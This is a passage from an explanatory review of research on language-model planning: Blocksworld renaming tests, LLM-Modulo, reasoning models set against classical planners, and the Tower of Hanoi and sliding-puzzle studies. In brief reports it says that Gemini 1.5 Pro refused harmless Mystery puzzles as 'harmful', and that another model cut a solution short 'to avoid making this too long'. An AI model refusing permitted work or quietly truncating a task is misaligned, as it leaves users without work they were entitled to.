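Self-checking lowered three of the four scores, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery plans. Its verdicts on Mystery plans were right 79.6% of the time, but rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%, because 397 of the 500 plans were wrong.

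On ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 was much better at checking plans. It wrongly rejected about 15% of the correct plans and accepted about 19% of the incorrect ones, and self-checking raised its score from 40% to 55%. The unqualified claim that language models can't check plans was therefore too strong, even for GPT-4.

Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the gain from the checking program came from having many guesses and a reliable way to recognise a good one, and that the content of the feedback mattered little. Three of the four rows fit that conclusion. But in ordinary Blocksworld, pointing out the first error gave 87%, compared with 68% for repeating the question, so GPT-4 does seem to have used the corrections there.

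### LLM-Modulo

To fix this, the group kept the language model but no longer had it do the checking. They called the design LLM-Modulo, after a family of methods in automated logic.

The model proposes a plan, and a set of critics checks it. Some critics test correctness, such as VAL for a PDDL task or a budget check for a holiday. Others judge style, and these can be language models themselves, since a flaw in style won't make the plan fail. A controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the model revises the plan. The loop ends when every correctness critic accepts the plan or the limit on rounds is reached. People help write the rules of a domain and clarify what the user wants, but they don't take part in the loop, so they can't do the planning themselves by giving the model hints.

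Valmeekam and colleagues had already tried the basic loop, using VAL as the critic. For each domain, they took 50 tasks that GPT-4 had failed on its first attempt and allowed up to 15 rounds of correction. GPT-4 then solved 82% of the Blocksworld tasks and 70% of the Logistics tasks. Solved tasks took between three and four rounds on average. These figures understate the whole system's success rate because they exclude tasks GPT-4 solved on its first attempt. It solved about 34% of ordinary Blocksworld tasks that way, so if the sample was typical of its failures, the loop would bring the total to about 88%.

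In Mystery Blocksworld, the loop produced correct plans for only 10% of the failed tasks, because a checker can't help much when nearly all of the model's suggestions are bad.

GPT-4's wrong plans were still useful starting points when the names were familiar. In ordinary Blocksworld, LPG, a classical planner that repairs flawed plans, needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan and about 20 from a random one. In the Mystery version, GPT-4's plans were slightly worse starting points than an empty plan.

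Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of LLM-Modulo. If someone has already written a task's rules in PDDL, a classical planner can often solve it with a tiny fraction of the computation. LLM-Modulo makes more sense for problems that are hard to express in PDDL, and they tested it on a travel-planning benchmark with budgets and preferences. The best earlier methods had a success rate of 0.7% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and LLM-Modulo improved on this about sixfold, to only about 4%.

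They also point out that people who use language models to write programs already work this way, because programming has no ready-made solver. A coding agent that runs tests after each change follows much the same loop.

### Does renaming test planning?

The step from "the score fell" to "the model was retrieving" is open to several objections.

People find renamed problems harder too, and would probably take longer over the version with feasting and craving than the one with blocks. The 50 people in the human study worked on ordinary Blocksworld, so their results don't show how much worse people would do on a renamed version. Kambhampati's group could reply that a patient person with a pencil would be slower but would still solve the problem by following the rules. That seems right to me about people, but most of the models in the table had little opportunity to slow down, because they usually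 answered without writing out any reasoning.

Stechly and colleagues complain, with some justice, that defenders of language models interpret results in a way that lets no test count against a model. These defenders treat success as generalisation, but explain failure by saying that the model wasn't trained on such tasks, the prompt was bad, or an untrained person would have failed too.

Renaming also makes the text harder to read, so a low score may partly reflect comprehension. There is good evidence that the form of the text mattered. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 ordinary tasks in English but only 75 in PDDL, even though the PDDL version has the same logic and meaningful names. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt the Mystery tasks on the grounds that answering would be harmful, which reflects its safety training and is not evidence about its planning.

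But misleading words can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 did no better with random strings (2%) than with words like "attack" and "pain" (4.3%). The researchers also tried including a translation back into ordinary Blocksworld terms in the prompt. Language models are good at translating, so if vocabulary had been the only obstacle, GPT-4 should have scored close to its ordinary 34%, but it scored only 10%. This is the best evidence against the reading objection, although it could also mean that GPT-4 was bad at translating and then planning in one answer.

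Failing a planning test doesn't show which ability a model lacks, but PlanBench includes simpler tasks that help identify it. In one, the model gets a starting state and a list of legal actions and has to give the resulting state. This requires no planning, but GPT-4 was right only 31.8% of the time. In another, the new task is identical to the solved example except that the parts of the goal are in a different order, so the model could copy the example's plan. GPT-4 still failed 23% of these.

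A system that makes such mistakes will fail at planning even if it can search for a plan. The low scores are good evidence that GPT-4 was an unreliable planner, and the drop under renaming is good evidence that it relied heavily on familiar words. These results don't establish that it did no planning at all, and they are even weaker evidence about what a different kind of training could achieve.

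### o1-preview

OpenAI's o1-preview was the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering. The group tested it within a week of its release. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks and 52.8% of the Mystery tasks, where no earlier model had solved more than 10%.

Because the Mystery tasks had been public for some time, Valmeekam and colleagues also made a new disguised version out of random strings, with the rules in PDDL. On this version, o1-preview solved 37.3% of the tasks, and it can't have memorised text that contained those strings. The group accepted that o1 differed from earlier models, describing them as approximate retrievers and o1 as an approximate reasoner.

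The result is hard to judge by the group's original standard, which was that renaming should not affect reasoning. o1-preview lost between 45 and 60 percentage points when the words were changed, but it could clearly still do a good deal from the rules alone. Dependence on words is a matter of degree, though the original argument had treated it as all or nothing. The model also slowed down much as a person might, averaging 83 seconds on a Mystery task and 40 on an ordinary one.

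o1-preview did worse on longer tasks in ordinary Blocksworld. The researchers made 110 of these, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. The model solved only 23.6% of them, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

Compounding errors at a fixed rate can't explain a drop this steep. Even if all the original plans had been only four steps long, a 97.8% success rate would imply about 80% at forty steps. So o1-preview must have made more errors per step on the larger tasks, or run out of reasoning tokens. There is some evidence for the second explanation. Its use of reasoning tokens rose with plan length and then levelled off, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had capped it.

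The researchers also gave the model 100 impossible tasks, made by adding a contradictory requirement to the goal. Every legal arrangement of blocks is reachable, so an unreachable goal must describe an arrangement that can't exist, which can be spotted without any search. The model correctly called 27% of the tasks impossible. In 19% of cases it returned an empty plan with no explanation, and in the other 54% it wrote a full plan that couldn't work. Earlier models almost never said that a task was impossible.

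When random strings replaced the names in the tasks, the model called 16% of the impossible tasks impossible, but also 11.5% of the solvable ones. Its claim that a disguised task had no solution was therefore very weak evidence that the task was impossible.

Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 tasks in each version, taking about a quarter of a second per task on average on a personal computer. Running o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 tasks, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4, and the group spent $1,897.55 on its o1 experiments in less than a week.

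In *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, the journal version of the study, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025) added that other methods could match o1 for the same spending on computation. They also found that o1 improved further when they made it part of an LLM-Modulo system.

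## Reasoning models against classical planners

By 2025, tasks with three to five blocks could no longer separate the best models, because o1-preview had already solved nearly all of them. Corrêa and colleagues gave models much harder tasks, like those planning researchers use to test their own programs. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, the first version of their paper, was a research note from November 2025. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5 matched LAMA, a strong classical planner. The 2026 version added newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and stronger planners.

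### The test

The eight domains come from the 2023 International Planning Competition. For each one, the researchers generated 45 new tasks, from very small to very large. The Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks, and the longest plan LAMA found for any of them had 1,194 actions.

Each model got one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't write a search program and run it. The prompt contained the domain and the task in PDDL, a solved task from each of two other domains, and a short checklist (for example, every action must be possible in the state where it is applied). This is stricter than PlanBench's one-shot prompt, whose worked example came from the same domain, so a model could try to adapt it. VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task.

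In the obfuscated version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects. These are the totals out of 360:

| System | Plain tasks solved | Obfuscated tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

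GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 are not reasoning models, and their scores match the near-zero results of the earlier period. Every model below them in the table is a reasoning model.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more plain tasks than Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 competition, but 3 fewer obfuscated ones. Each task was attempted only once, and another run could easily change the totals by a few, so it is safer to call the two level. Obfuscating the tasks by renaming reduced the number solved by 41% for DeepSeek-R1 and 26% for GPT-5, but only 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kambhampati's group had treated a large drop under renaming as the sign of retrieval, and by that standard Gemini 3.1 Pro shows little sign of it.

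### Where models win and lose

The totals hide big differences between domains. The first version of the paper gives this breakdown for GPT-5, with 45 tasks in each row:

| Domain | What the plan must do | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 |
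| Floortile | paint a pattern on floor tiles with robots | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Transport | deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| Sokoban | push boxes onto goal squares in a grid | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Blocksworld | rebuild towers of blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Miconic | take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |

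GPT-5 tied with LAMA overall only because it solved more tasks in Spanner and Childsnack. In the other six domains together, LAMA solved 171 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122. A different mix of domains would have changed the result.

The Spanner domain shows how a model can beat a planner without searching better. Each spanner can tighten only one nut and the agent can't walk back, so it has to pick up enough spanners on its way to the gate. A person can see this quickly from the rules. The planner LAMA estimates its distance to the goal using a simplified version of the task in which actions never make anything false. In that version one spanner can tighten every nut, so collecting a second doesn't improve the estimate.

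Sokoban has no simple rule of thumb. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make the goal unreachable, and the planner has to look ahead. GPT-5 solved a third of the Sokoban tasks, and fewer than a sixth when the names were scrambled.

Miconic is easy in principle, since taking passengers one at a time always works, but the largest tasks have 470 passengers and LAMA's longest plan had 1,438 actions. The models probably lose to classical planners there because they make mistakes keeping track of such long plans. That is a different weakness from failing to look ahead, although either one counts as a failed task.

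Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, found similar unevenness in slightly older models. They gave nine models 93 tasks in five domains. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in "thinking" mode, each solved 63.4%, compared with 97.9% for Fast Downward. Three reasoning models each solved all 20 Blocksworld tasks. In Tidybot, where a robot tidies a house, no model solved more than one of the 19 tasks, while Fast Downward solved 17.

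Plan length doesn't explain the Tidybot result. Fast Downward's plans averaged about 40 actions both there and in Satellite, a domain about scheduling space photographs, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 17 of 20 tasks. Unlike Satellite, Tidybot requires the model to keep track of a layout, because objects get in each other's way and the robot's gripper has a limited reach. In Barman, where a robot mixes drinks using a few glasses that must be clean before it fills them, o1 solved 4 of 14 tasks and no other model solved more than one.

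Goebel and Zips leave open whether the models solved tasks in the familiar domains by reasoning or by recalling solutions. The tasks came from competitions between 2000 and 2014, so they could have been in the models' training data. Even models without reasoning training did very well on lift tasks. Goebel and Zips take this as a hint of recall, though lift tasks are also easy.

### Had the models seen it before?

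Corrêa and colleagues made new tasks, so it is very unlikely that any model had memorised the plans. But the domains are old, and papers, lecture notes and code explain how to solve them. A model could have learned a general method for Blocksworld and applied it to a new arrangement of blocks.

Obfuscation replaces familiar terms with random strings to keep a model from relying on what it remembers about a domain. But Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, and in those four it could have translated the strings back and used whatever it remembered.

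If recognition were propping up the score, Gemini should have lost much less on the domains it recognised than on the others. It didn't:

| Domains | Plain tasks solved (of 180) | Obfuscated tasks solved (of 180) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised | 104 | 97 | 7 |
| Four that it did not | 141 | 134 | 7 |

In the second group, Gemini solved about three quarters of the tasks even though the names were meaningless and it showed no sign of recognizing the domain. This is the study's best evidence that a model can plan from the rules it is given.

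The comparison has weaknesses. Gemini may have recognised some domains without writing that down. The two groups also aren't well matched, because Gemini solved 58% of the plain tasks in the recognised domains, against 78% in the others. With losses this small, a moderate effect of recognition could go unnoticed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only nine fewer tasks overall after renaming, but that total combines larger losses in some domains with gains in others. It solved 14 fewer tasks in Miconic and 13 fewer in Childsnack, but 9 more in Spanner and 7 more in Blocksworld. It is unclear why scrambled names would help with Blocksworld. Some of these changes may be due to chance, or familiar names may sometimes lead the model to apply a routine carelessly.

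Names also affect how much reasoning a model uses. On the tasks it solved, Gemini 2.5 Pro used many more reasoning tokens when the names were random. *EvoPlan* (2026), a paper on robot planning, reports the same effect from the misleading words in Mystery Blocksworld. They lengthened the reasoning of the open model Qwen3-32B so much that it needed a larger token budget to score well. Some of the harm from renaming therefore now appears as longer reasoning rather than wrong answers. If the token budget is too small, the wrong answers return, which may account for some of the sharp drops in accuracy in earlier tests.

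### Mystery Blocksworld after o1

The models of 2025 do much better on Mystery Blocksworld than o1-preview, which solved 52.8% of the tasks. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, ran five models on 100 of the tasks, three times each. They also tried a second set-up, in which the model describes the task in a logic-programming language, a conventional solver searches for the answer, and the model revises its description after seeing the solver's output.

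| Model | Alone | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 98.3% |
| o4-mini | 81.0% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 79.7% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.3% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.3% | 13.7% |

The DeepSeek rows are the most informative because V3 and R1 were built on the same pretrained network, but only R1 uses long reasoning. V3 scores 10%, about the same as the best models before o1. R1's extra 69 points therefore come mostly from its later training and the long reasoning that training produces, and most of the knowledge needed to solve these tasks must already have been present in V3.

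These tasks have been public for years, so some models may have trained on them or on discussions of them. They are also small. Many of the 45 obfuscated Blocksworld tasks used by Corrêa and colleagues have far more blocks, and DeepSeek-R1 solved only 3 of the 45.

The solver made Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly perfect but made o4-mini worse. When the solver does the search, the model has to state the rules correctly, which is a separate skill from searching. Ishay and Lee suggest that Flash is relatively better at writing code and o4-mini at reasoning directly.

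### Does following a recipe count?

Gemini 3.1 Pro was planning in the plainest sense when it used the unstack-and-rebuild recipe in Blocksworld, since its plans work and the tasks are new. But sceptics can fairly question whether this counts as planning, because the recipe avoids the problem of actions that interfere with each other, which they originally doubted the models could handle.

It also matters whether a model worked out the recipe or remembered it. Using the rules to work out a recipe that solves every task in a domain, which planning researchers call "generalised planning", is arguably a greater achievement than solving one task. Remembering the recipe from a textbook is a much smaller one. The finished plan looks the same either way, so Blocksworld scores can't show which the model did. The domains that Gemini didn't recognise are better evidence, and so is Sokoban, where no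 simple recipe exists.

Scoring plans only by validity also hides unnecessary actions. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) measures how close Gemini 3 Pro comes to the shortest plan. In most of the paper's Blocksworld tasks, each tower contains at most one block that the goal mentions. The shortest plan for these tasks takes two actions for every block in the way, plus two for every goal block after the first.

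Gemini found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks, so it doesn't always unstack everything. In one summary of its reasoning, it listed the blocks on top of the two it needed and left the other towers alone. It used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan at every task size, which suggests it worked through the towers one block at a time. It also found shortest plans when the researchers rewrote the towers as an abstract graph with no mention of blocks, though it began to fail at smaller task sizes than in the block version.

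The abstract describes this as "near-perfect precision", but some of the paper's results are weaker. In the series with growing numbers of goal blocks, Gemini solved about 58% of the tasks and found a shortest plan for only 21%. With two goal blocks in each tower, which made the subproblems interdependent, it still solved about 58% but found a shortest plan for only 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Gemini seems to be good at splitting a task into separate pieces, but to fall back on a cruder method when the pieces interact. The Sussman anomaly is a small example of the same difficulty.

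LAMA failed in that series at about 25 goal blocks, but it had only 60 seconds per task. It is also a general-purpose planner, far slower on Blocksworld than programs written specifically for that domain.

### Cost and guarantees

LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of GPU memory. The GPT-5 runs cost about $100 for 720 tasks, or 14 cents each, a third of what o1-preview cost per task on much smaller problems. Models have become cheaper as well as better, but they remain far more expensive than a planner. LAMA might solve somewhat more tasks with a comparable budget, but the gain could be modest because search effort tends to grow very fast with task size.

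Some classical planners can prove that a plan is the shortest possible or that a task has no solution, but a reasoning model's output proves neither. The study tested only satisficing planning, in which any valid plan counts, on solvable tasks, where these guarantees matter least.

Even Jendrik Seipp, who co-wrote the study, said at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that using a language model as a planner is "rarely the best choice" in practice. He argued for having models write parts of planners instead. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shift across the field, made to improve reliability and efficiency.

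One such part is a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal, which the search uses to choose where to look next. An online *leaderboard* covers the same eight domains with 90 tasks in each. A simple planner using heuristics written by GPT-5 solved 450 of the 720 tasks, including all 90 in Miconic, where GPT-5 had failed 10 of 45 tasks when it wrote the plans itself. The two task sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that long bookkeeping was the obstacle in Miconic. Sokoban stayed hard, with 30 of 90 solved, the same one-third rate as before. Here the planner does the searching, and the model contributes an understanding of what counts as progress in each domain.

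### Recent papers and recent models

Recent papers can test older models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi renamed a growing share of the terms in 40 Blocksworld tasks. Success fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 47.5% with half the terms renamed and 40% with all of them renamed. The gradual decline is informative, but the model was Qwen 2.5-72B, which dates from 2024 and is not a reasoning model, so the result confirms what was already known about that generation.

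*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) described 50 tasks in plain English and checked every action against a PDDL model that the systems couldn't see. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a whole plan in advance. When agents acted step by step, and one impossible action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40%.

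That gap came from how the agents behaved. Acting step by step was no harder than planning in advance, because an agent could have read the task, written out a full plan and then carried it out. The agents mostly acted without first checking the current state. They also recognised unsolvable tasks less than 10% of the time, a weakness that o1-preview had shown two years earlier. These figures may not carry over to the strongest current models, because one of the four tested was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model from early 2025, and results varied more between models than between ways of prompting them.

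No PDDL test of GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 seems to have been published yet. The closest test is in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), which has models plan physical actions from images. GPT-6 Astra scored 43.1, just below the 43.9 of a far smaller model that the researchers had trained for such tasks. A model can fail this kind of test by misreading the image, so the score isn't comparable with results on tasks that state every fact in text.

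## Where reasoning models still fail in controlled puzzles

Reasoning models have matched strong classical planners in the competition domains, but in 2025 and 2026 several research groups reported that they fail on children's puzzles. Part of the explanation is that a puzzle score depends on three abilities. Choosing a plan means deciding which steps to take and in what order. State tracking means knowing the puzzle's current state, such as which disk is on top of each peg. Execution means carrying out the chosen steps, sometimes hundreds, without error. A model that chooses the right plan but loses track of the state at move 90 scores zero, the same as a model that had no plan.

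### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued in a widely reported paper that reasoning models break down on puzzles past a certain size. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
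| Checker Jumping | swap n red and n blue checkers by sliding and jumping, never moving backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | ferry n actors and their n agents in a small boat; no actor may be with another agent unless their own is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
| Blocks World | merge two stacks into one, alternating between them | roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

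"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long reasoning, as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, without tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and any attempt with an illegal move failed.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models pulled ahead at medium sizes, but on larger puzzles all the scores fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. It began at far fewer moves in Checker Jumping (24) and River Crossing (11). Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower (31 moves) almost every time, but made its first mistake in a three-pair River Crossing puzzle as early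 as the fourth move.

The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the collapse they began to write less, although they were mostly well short of their token limits. The drop was clearest in o3-mini. When the researchers put a solution algorithm in the prompt, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues argue that following an algorithm should take much less computation than devising one, so they conclude that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps.

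A steady error rate per move may partly explain why accuracy in Hanoi collapses so suddenly. Solving n + 1 disks means solving n disks twice, with one extra move in between, so the chance of success roughly squares with each added disk. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts. Squaring that gives 3.3%, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts, and R1's score did collapse at nine disks.

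The models made more errors per move on larger puzzles, even near the start, so a steady error rate doesn't fully explain their failures. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and answers in code

Lawsen (2025) argued in a reply the same month that the collapse came from the design of the experiments. Claude Opus largely wrote the reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*.

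The most damaging objection was that Apple had marked models as failing on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. With a three-seat boat, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs. The Apple researchers removed these cases from a revised version of the paper. They replied that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable, so the error didn't explain those models' failure.

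The objection about output length is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a Hanoi solution with 12 or 13 disks, and most models collapsed before nine. Lawsen concedes this but thinks that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, and cites one that broke off a solution "to avoid making this too long". Such behaviour could explain some of the falling effort, but not an illegal move at move 40.

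Lawsen also asked several models for a short Lua program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. The models nearly always got this right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Many textbooks contain this program, so writing it shows that a model knows a general plan for the puzzle, not that it worked one out. But the result still undercuts Apple's interpretation, because if a model already has a correct general plan, its failure to list the moves isn't a failure to choose a plan.

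The Tower of Hanoi can be solved without search. Every second move shifts the smallest disk one peg, always in the same direction. Each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Anyone who knows this rule only has to keep track of the disks and avoid mistakes.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the output-length explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to give only a few moves at a time, and each new request started from the position reached so far, so no single answer had to be long. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Its reasoning per request also became shorter on the towers it couldn't solve, so the length of the required answer can't be the only reason for the drop in effort. Starting in the middle adds its own difficulty, because the model has to work out again which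 part of the solution it is in. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks. They made mostly legal moves but went back and forth without making progress.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues got very different results on River Crossing when they restricted it to solvable cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-seat boats, where the models in Apple's study had mostly failed at three pairs. With a four-seat boat, it reliably moved 100 pairs across. It did worst with four and five pairs and a three-seat boat.

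This pattern makes sense given the solutions. With four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back, which leaves one more pair on the far bank each time. Every actor stays with the right agent, so no crossing breaks the rule, and the model only has to repeat the cycle for 197 crossings. With three seats, two pairs don't fit, so some actors and agents have to separate, and most ways of separating them break the rule or don't lead to a solution. The model has to find a sequence that works, even though five pairs need only about a dozen crossings.

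### Execution when the plan is given

Researchers can measure execution alone by giving the model the plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) does this with a deliberately simple task. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. The model then receives a sequence of these words and must look up each number and add it to a running total. The sequence is the plan and the list is all the knowledge the model needs, so any mistake must come from looking up, adding or remembering the total.

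In one version, the model received one word per turn and had to reply immediately with the new total. The open model Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but more than half of its runs had at least one mistake within 15 turns. Larger models went more turns without a mistake, although the task needs no extra knowledge.

The error rate also rose as the conversation went on, and Sinha and colleagues found out why by editing the history. If they filled the earlier turns with correct totals, the largest models were still close to perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals they inserted, the more errors the models made afterwards, and larger models were no more resistant. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in a likely way tends to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't show the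 effect, so self-conditioning may explain a good deal about older models, but it doesn't obviously explain why the reasoning models failed at Hanoi.

In another version, the model received many words at once. The researchers searched for the longest sequence that it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the error rate per step that this would imply if errors were equally likely at every step:

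| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | about 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 1 in 540 |

DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get past six steps without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed more than 100. These differences are much larger than ordinary test scores would suggest, because a small change in the error rate per step greatly changes the chance of a faultless run. The paper's title calls this an "illusion" because progress that seems to level off on short questions can mean large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

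Sinha and colleagues attribute the Hanoi failures to execution, because the models followed the correct solution for many moves before they went wrong. Apple's experiment with the supplied algorithm fits this explanation well, since supplying the algorithm wouldn't help models that could already produce it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit of 120 simple steps is also of the same order as the 127 to 255 moves at which Hanoi became too hard for it, though a Hanoi move is hardly equivalent to an addition.

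The Apple researchers tried to address the objection that Hanoi's solution is already familiar by supplying an algorithm for Checker Jumping too, and it didn't help either. But that algorithm is just to try every legal move and backtrack when stuck, so the model still has to do nearly all of the searching itself. The Checker Jumping result therefore can't separate planning from execution as the Hanoi result can.

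Sinha and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in using addition to test execution. The order of the additions doesn't matter, so a model could add groups of numbers separately and combine the totals. In most planning tasks, each step depends on the state left by the previous one.

### Counting squares in a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) found that models still failed at a planning puzzle after nearly all the choice was removed. The puzzle is a version of Sokoban, a box-pushing game, with one box in a corridor one square wide, the player at one end and the goal at the other. The player only has to keep moving in the same direction, so for a corridor running left to right, the solution is "right" repeated the correct number of times.

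DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and the open model GPT-oss 120B each had eight attempts at every map of a corridor 5 to 100 squares long, in four orientations. The maps were drawn in text characters, with "#" for walls and spaces for empty floor. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens, including their reasoning, and an answer counted only if it matched the solution exactly. Accuracy fell steeply once the solution needed more than 25 to 30 moves and was close to zero in the longest corridors.

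Monti and colleagues say the main cause is probably miscounting, which seems much more accurate than their description of this as a limit on forward planning. A corridor requires no looking ahead, but a model that finds the correct strategy still fails the test if it counts 41 spaces as 40. Counting long runs of identical characters is a known weakness of language models, which process text in tokens that can contain several characters.

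The experiment with planning tools supports this reading. GPT-5-mini described the map in PDDL, using a domain file that the researchers had written and checked, and a classical planner then solved the resulting problem. This gave only a modest improvement. Only seven of the 320 runs contained syntax errors, but many described a corridor of the wrong length. The planner took over the search from the model but couldn't correct these errors in the map. Vertical corridors, where each square is on a separate line, were harder than horizontal ones, even though the puzzle is the same.

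Unlike the Apple researchers, Monti and colleagues found that the models wrote more as the task got harder. In long corridors, they often repeated the same move or thought until they ran out of tokens. Reasoning models therefore do not always reduce their effort when a puzzle is beyond their ability.

### A small puzzle that needs search

The 8-puzzle is a better test of choosing a plan. It has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Each of the 181,440 solvable arrangements can be solved in 31 moves or fewer. The plans are short, but there is no single cycle of moves to repeat, and getting one tile into place often means displacing another.

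In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (November 2025) gave 50 sliding-tile puzzles to GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and the small model Llama 3.1 8B, without letting them run code. GPT-5 did best. It solved 30% when the prompt showed it how to search by estimating each tile's distance from its place, and about 8% when given only the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle, and Llama solved none. Gemini's most common failure was an illegal move, a sign that it had lost track of the board.

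The researchers then gave each model up to three more attempts at the puzzles it had failed, starting from the last valid position. When they also told GPT-5 what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest solution needed, its total success rate rose to 68%. GPT-5 took about 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens per solved puzzle, and its solutions averaged 49 moves when 21 would have been enough.

In one part of the study, the researchers showed the model the board, its previous move and a list of legal moves on each turn, so it only had to choose one from the list. No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5 returned to an earlier position every time, which ended the attempt. GPT-5-mini mostly avoided this but used up its 50 moves. On average, it made nearly 47 legal moves and ended only about six moves closer to the goal.

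Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence of weak planning once state tracking is no longer a problem. But the new procedure also stopped the models from keeping their earlier reasoning. Each request was separate, so a model that had worked out a 20-move solution could play only its first move and then had to begin again without its notes. It could see its last move but not the positions before that, so it couldn't recognise a longer loop. A perfect planner would still succeed, since it would find a shortest solution each time and always move closer to the goal. A planner that finds decent but indirect solutions could easily follow one on this turn and a different one on the next, and go round in circles. GPT-5 solved 30% of the same puzzles when it could write out a whole plan, so its score of zero here is better evidence of trouble planning without memory than of weak planning in general.

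The 30% figure is harder to dismiss. It is close to GPT-5's success rate on competition Sokoban tasks, where it solved a third. Looking ahead helps in both puzzles, and neither can be solved by a simple procedure.

### Asking about the parts of planning

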